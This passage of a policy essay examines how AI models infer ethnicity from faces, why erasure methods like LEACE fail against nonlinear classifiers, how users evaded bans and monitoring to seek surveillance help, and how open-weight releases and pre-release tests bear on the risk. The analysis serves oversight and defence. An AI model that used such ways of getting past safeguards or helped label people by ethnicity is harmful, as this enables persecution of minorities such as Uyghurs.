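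Suppose each embedding has two numbers. In group A, the first number is always 1 and the second is 1 or −1, equally often. In group B, the first is always −1 and the second is always 0. LEACE sets the first number to 0 for everyone and leaves the second alone, because its average is 0 in both groups. No weighted sum of the two numbers can now separate the groups reliably. However, squaring the second number gives 1 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone in group B, which separates them perfectly.

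*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that real embeddings have the same weakness. The researchers applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity faces from four models, including CLIP, and tried to recover the erased traits. The table gives the AUC for each attempt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Attempt to recover the trait | AUC after erasure |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, on the faces used to compute the correction | 0.5 |
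| Linear classifier, on new faces | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Small neural network, on new faces | 0.86 to 0.90 |

A developer that checked only with a linear probe on its own data would conclude that the trait was gone. The dataset has no ethnicity labels, so He and colleagues used traits such as high cheekbones instead. Results for ethnicity could differ, but the classifiers that best recovered it from face recognition embeddings were also neural networks.

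### Why related features limit erasure

Even a perfect eraser leaves information about ethnicity in anything else the model is allowed to recognise. Suppose that 60 per cent of a minority's members in a photo collection wear a certain cap, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. Someone who knows only whether each person wears the cap can identify members of the minority with an AUC of:

1/2 + (0.60 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.775

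Erasing ethnicity won't change this unless the developer also makes the model worse at recognising caps.

He and colleagues proved a related limit for developers who want to preserve a useful feature that is correlated with the trait. No correction can hide the trait from linear classifiers both across everyone and within the groups with and without the feature, unless it also stops those classifiers from recognising the feature. If the cap stays recognisable to a linear classifier, hiding ethnicity across the whole collection would still leave a linear signal of it among the people who wear the cap, the people who don't, or both.

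Their medical example used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Of the X-rays with a chest tube, 88 per cent also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without. The team treated the tube as private, because it reveals past treatment, and the collapsed lung as the diagnosis doctors needed. Erasing the tube cut a linear classifier's AUC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. Yet an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771.

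A modified version of LEACE, which erases information about the tube only within each diagnosis, restored the AUC for the diagnosis to 0.865 but left the tube about as detectable as before. Another published method, which subtracts the average difference between the groups, made the tube easier for a neural network to detect within each diagnosis than it was in the untouched embeddings.

Öztürk and colleagues met the same trade-off when they hid ethnicity in face recognition embeddings. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) cites other approaches, such as adversarial training, which trains a model against a second model that learns to recover the trait, and unlearning, which trains a model to forget the trait. These approaches are also meant to preserve the model's other abilities, so the same trade-off arises wherever ethnicity is correlated with something useful.

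LEACE also needs trait labels to compute its correction, so erasing "Uyghur" would require a labelled collection of Uyghur faces, which is dangerous to create. Erasing broad groups such as "Asian" and "white" instead would probably leave much of the difference between Uyghurs and Han Chinese in the embeddings. Erasure works only if customers receive the corrected embeddings, which the developer can't ensure once the original weights are public.

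### Usage policies

A usage policy is a contract that sets out what customers may not do with a model. Anthropic's policy prohibits some uses and sets extra requirements for others that are high-risk. The most useful clause against ethnicity detection would ban biometric categorisation, which the EU's AI Act restricts.

Such a clause could cover more than the Act does, because a developer could apply it to national security work and sales abroad. It could also name both ethnicity and race, and include inferences from clothing or a shop sign, which may not count as biometric data.

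A policy gives the developer grounds to close an account, but this only stops misuse if the developer notices the breach and the customer needs that particular model. Even a simple rule can be easy to evade. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, but its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who got around this with VPNs, which hide a user's location.

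It's also hard to judge a customer's purpose from the requests. A company that asks a model to label the race of 10,000 faces might be auditing its own face recognition for bias or building a police filter, and it could send the same pictures and questions in either case. Developers could require customers to explain such work in advance, as they already do for some sensitive uses. Anthropic, for example, vets the life scientists who get a version of its model with looser restrictions on biology. Its September 2026 card describes no similar process for analysing faces.

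### Monitoring accounts

Developers that run a model on their own servers can monitor customers' use for breaches of their rules. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) explains that the company's investigators look for patterns of behaviour because a single request is often ambiguous. OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024, but that figure counts only the ones it caught and covers scams, hacking and propaganda as well as surveillance.

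According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025), the company banned a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk, a category the proposal didn't define.

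The tool would have used records, not faces, so it wasn't ethnicity detection. The user asked only for a general proposal, not for help building anything. OpenAI couldn't confirm what technology the user had in mind or whether any Chinese government body had used such a tool. OpenAI's June 2026 report makes the stronger claim that "Chinese government entities" had asked for help with the proposal, but it gives no new evidence for this.

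But the purpose resembles that of Dahua's "real-time warning for non-local Uighurs", because both were meant to tell police when Uyghurs arrived from elsewhere. The case is evidence that at least one person, probably working for the state, still wanted such a warning in 2025 and used a general chat model for the paperwork.

Monitoring can catch misuse when a request reveals its purpose. In this case, the user described the target group and the purpose in plain words, so an investigator who read the request could see the problem. Someone who used a model to label faces would have less reason to explain why. A developer that sold embeddings would see only pictures coming in and lists of numbers going out, while the customer trained and ran the ethnicity classifier elsewhere.

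OpenAI doesn't report that ChatGPT refused to help with the Uyghur proposal. In a later case, a user asked for a concept for a system that would monitor public opinion online and collect posts by "key persons". ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but didn't explain how to collect it. OpenAI banned both accounts after the requests, so the users may have kept whatever ChatGPT had written.

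A banned user can also switch to another model. OpenAI found that people it banned increasingly used several companies' models, and one group working in Chinese had asked ChatGPT how to automate its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI also says the strategy behind some of China's online influence operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models that the operators run themselves. If police ran their own copy of a model that can sort faces by ethnicity, its developer could not read their requests or ban their account.

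## Should the risk of ethnicity inference affect whether model weights are released?

The risk of ethnicity inference should usually affect how a developer releases a model more than whether it does. Chinese vendors had dedicated ethnicity detectors before today's open models existed, and anyone can already download a model that sorts faces into broad ethnic groups, so releasing one more general model usually adds little risk. Withholding makes more sense for a model that could identify members of a small minority better than anything already public. No developer appears to publish a test that would show whether its model can do this.

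### What each kind of release gives up

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model and change it. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, give them to vetted users, or publish them. The table shows how well the developer's safeguards remain effective under each option.

| | Hosted access | Weights for vetted users | Open weights |
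|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving pictures out of training | Holds | Holds until users train the model further | Holds until somebody trains the model further |
| Refusal training | Works, with gaps | Users can remove it | Anyone can remove it |
| Monitoring | Developer can see requests | Depends on the agreement | None by default |
| Terms of use | Developer can close accounts | Developer can end the agreement | Hard to enforce |
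| Reversing the release | Developer can withdraw the model | Only if users delete every copy | Impossible |

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can publish a closed model later but can't take back one it has already published. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes model weights. It sets a lower danger threshold for open models than for hosted ones, because a skilled team can remove an open model's refusals and share the altered copy with people who couldn't have removed them themselves.

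Ethnicity inference often doesn't even require removing a model's refusals. Models like CLIP return embeddings and have no refusals. Several open chat models named a race for every face that Atabuzzaman and Thomas showed them.

Vetted access can also fail. Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers it approved case by case, but somebody leaked the weights a week later, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). If vetted users work on the developer's servers instead, they have no copy of the weights to leak, but they can run only the tests the developer allows.

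Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and opened an API, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The delay gave Z.AI time to find problems while it could still withhold the weights, but once they were out, it had no more control than any other open developer.

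### What Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did

In December 2018 Google said its cloud division had chosen not to offer general-purpose face recognition through an API before working through "important technology and policy questions". Google's *Our approach to facial recognition* lists fairness, privacy and surveillance that violates international norms as its concerns. Waiting left Google free to decide later, but it couldn't stop other companies from going ahead, and Megvii's "Uyghur alert" had already passed its test in January 2018.

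Google's decision also covered naming people but not describing them. In Elobaid's 2026 tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash never refused a question about a person in a picture, including questions about which country the person came from.

In June 2022, Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced the end of face-analysis functions that inferred emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers lost access immediately, and existing ones kept it until 30 June 2023. Microsoft said that experts disagree about what an emotion is, and that customers could use predicted traits to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. Ethnicity wasn't on the list, but Microsoft's argument about discrimination applies to it at least as strongly as to hair.

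Microsoft also began requiring customers to apply for access to face recognition and explain how they would use it. It kept the withdrawn attributes for controlled accessibility uses, such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. It could control access this way because the software ran on its own servers. Former customers could switch to a free tool such as DeepFace, so the withdrawal ended only Microsoft's part in the practice.

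OpenAI, by contrast, published the weights of CLIP, although its researchers had warned that the model could make niche surveillance uses possible. It released them with a model card, a document describing a model's intended uses and limits. In the card, OpenAI called surveillance and face recognition "always out-of-scope regardless of performance of the model", because using AI for such tasks could be premature. It also ruled out all other deployed uses for the time being, and advised against undeployed uses, such as image search in a constrained setting, without first testing the model thoroughly for them.

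The card had no legal force. CLIP's licence does not limit what the model can be used for, as Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools, tells its customers. Developers built CLIP into many other products, including the chat model LLaVA-1.5. The version behind Verkada's video search was trained on five times as many pictures as OpenAI's original, so other developers apparently trained it from scratch using the published method. Withholding OpenAI's weights might therefore only have delayed such products.

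### The case that one more model adds little

The usual way to judge an open release is by its marginal risk, which compares the world with the release to the world without it:

marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes the weights − risk if it doesn't

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus for judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and older software. A release can therefore have a low marginal risk even when the overall risk is high.

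In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) divide the analysis into six steps. They checked studies of seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found that the studies of six kinds had skipped or only partly completed some steps. Surveillance wasn't among the seven. The table applies their steps to ethnicity inference by two possible users.

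| Step | Police in China | A small security firm elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Alarms for Uyghurs | Sorting visitors by broad ethnic group |
| Risk without the new model | High, because vendors had working software by 2018 | Moderate, because free classifiers exist |
| Existing defences | Very few | Discrimination law and, in the EU, the AI Act |
| Evidence that open models add risk | Indirect | Indirect |
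| Possible new defences | Few that outsiders could impose | Filters in finished products, rules for sellers |
| Main uncertainty | How well open models recognise Uyghurs | Whether cost was holding buyers back |

The argument that releasing model weights adds little risk is strongest for the Chinese police, who don't depend on American developers for ethnicity detection. Chinese companies also publish strong general models. Two of them, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, named the right racial group for most faces in Atabuzzaman and Thomas's tests. Withholding a similar American model would deprive these police of almost nothing.

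The Chinese state has also paid for capabilities that the market didn't supply. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen et al., 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because too few customers use those languages. The Ministry of Education therefore set up a laboratory at Minzu University of China in 2023. It builds language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean and works on using them to monitor public opinion in posts that include pictures and video. A government that funds this work would presumably also pay for a better face classifier.

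But the laboratory is also evidence that the state had to spend money and time because of weaknesses in general models. A free model that understood Uyghur posts well would have saved both. Nobody has publicly tested whether general models are equally weak at recognising members of small ethnic groups in photographs. If they are, a model that did it well would be very useful to police who wanted that ability.

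Defenders of open release also argue that it allows independent audits, and much of the evidence that models infer ethnicity comes from open models. Sony and colleagues could train classifiers on the embeddings of 41 models because the models were public. By contrast, a hosted Claude model refused every ethnicity question in the MMDT safety benchmark, which protected the people in the pictures but kept the testers from measuring what the model could infer.

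Kapoor and colleagues add that outside scrutiny, including by members of the groups most at risk, has revealed problems that developers missed. With open weights, a Uyghur organisation abroad could test a model without asking its developer. A developer could give vetted auditors similar access on its own servers, but it would choose the auditors. Open weights don't include the training data, though, so auditors couldn't use them to count how many captions mention Uyghurs.

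### Small buyers and private copies

The marginal-risk argument is weaker for buyers who don't already have a detector. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop could already produce these, but open image models made them much easier to create for people without special skills. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws, partly because defenders can use the same software to fix the flaws.

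Ethnicity inference is closer to the fake images, because the people a camera labels can't use the same model to protect themselves. It may be harder to counter in one respect, since a website can take down a fake image but an ethnicity label can stay inside a private system where no outsider sees it.

How much easier another open model would make ethnicity inference depends on the category. CLIP can already sort faces into broad groups using only typed captions, which takes little skill or equipment. Tse and colleagues point out that running and adapting the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits who can misuse them. That barrier doesn't apply to inferring broad groups, because much smaller models are good enough.

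Small public bodies adopt open models quickly. Ryan and colleagues report that in February 2025, the month after DeepSeek released its R1 model with open weights, the city of Hangzhou said it had added R1 to its "City Brain", a system for processing city data. Police in Weiyuan County, in Gansu province, described a DeepSeek-based platform that could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles using video feeds and other data. Ryan and colleagues warn that agencies and vendors have reasons to exaggerate such claims, and R1 itself handles only text, so it couldn't have labelled a face. The Weiyuan case is evidence that a county police force can start using a free model within weeks of its release, but it isn't evidence of ethnicity inference.

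The best documented case of surveillance developers using an American open model also involved text. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of banned ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China. Their users wrote sales pitches for a tool that would search posts on platforms such as X and Facebook for calls to attend protests about human rights in China, and report them to Chinese authorities. They also had ChatGPT translate and analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests in Western cities.

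One user asked ChatGPT to correct code for the tool. The code most often referred to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, run through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had used the code.

Meta replied that its model, if involved, was probably one of many available to the users, including Chinese ones, and that Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as American ones (The Star, *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool*, 2025). Meta's statement has some support, because the same ChatGPT account also mentioned Alibaba's Qwen and a DeepSeek model. If Meta hadn't published Llama, the developers could probably have built the tool anyway.

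But Meta's reply doesn't address monitoring. OpenAI bans using its models for unauthorised monitoring of individuals, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), and it could enforce the ban by closing the accounts involved. Meta had no similar way to stop someone running Llama on a private computer. The Llama code was discovered only because its developer asked a competitor's hosted model for help, and a more careful developer could have asked another open model.

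Monitoring a hosted service has limits too. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI called the accounts it had banned a limited snapshot and said they were consistent with individuals using ChatGPT rather than large-scale adoption by institutions. An institution that wanted to label millions of faces would have good reason to run its own model.

Marginal risk also works poorly as a rule for a whole industry. Suppose ten developers each plan to publish a model that can recognise a particular minority. After the first release makes the ability public, the other nine can each truthfully say that their model adds almost nothing. If all ten decide at the same time, each can argue that somebody else will publish anyway. Tse and colleagues note the related danger that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and they recommend periodic reviews of the overall trend. The first release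 happened years ago for broad ethnic groups but may not have happened yet for narrow ones, so a developer whose model is unusually good at recognising a narrow group has more reason to hold back its weights.

### A test before release

A developer can't weigh the risk of ethnicity inference in a release decision without testing how well the model has learned to infer ethnicity and similar traits through general training. A useful evaluation would measure how much information about these traits the embeddings contain, how the model responds when asked to infer them, and how much it adds to what public tools can already do.

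For the embeddings, the developer would train classifiers on some people's pictures and test them on other people's. It should use a small neural network as well as a linear probe, because He and colleagues found that the probe can miss a trait that the network easily detects. It should also report accuracy separately for each group, since an average can hide complete failure on a small one.

To test the model's answers, the developer would ask it to choose among ethnic groups and would count its refusals, correct answers and false alarms. The developer should repeat the test on a version of the model with refusals removed, because Tse and colleagues argue that developers should assess an open model by what a well-resourced user could get from it after further training.

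The developer would then subtract the best public model's score on the same task. If the new model is right for 83 per cent of faces and the best public one for 80 per cent, the release adds 3 points. With 1,000 test faces for each model, that gap could be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 points. With 10,000 faces each, the margin falls to about 1.1 points.

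The narrow categories that matter most are also the hardest to test, because a collection of labelled Uyghur faces would itself be dangerous. A developer could start by counting how often the training captions name each of a long list of peoples. It could also use pictures of volunteers to test how well the model distinguishes between neighbouring peoples who face little persecution. These tests would not show how well the model recognises Uyghurs, but an unusually high result on either would be a reason to delay releasing the weights.

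To avoid giving police a ranking of models, the developer could publish only its method and whether the model beat existing public tools by more than a set margin, and let an outside auditor check the figures.

OpenAI came closest to testing for ethnicity inference when it measured how accurately CLIP and GPT-4V recognised race, but its system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-6 Astra include no such test. Tse and colleagues list cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control as areas that need red lines, but not ethnicity inference.

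Developers already make this kind of comparison for other dangers. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and about the same as leading Chinese open models. An equivalent test for inferring broad ethnic groups would need only public face datasets and downloadable models.
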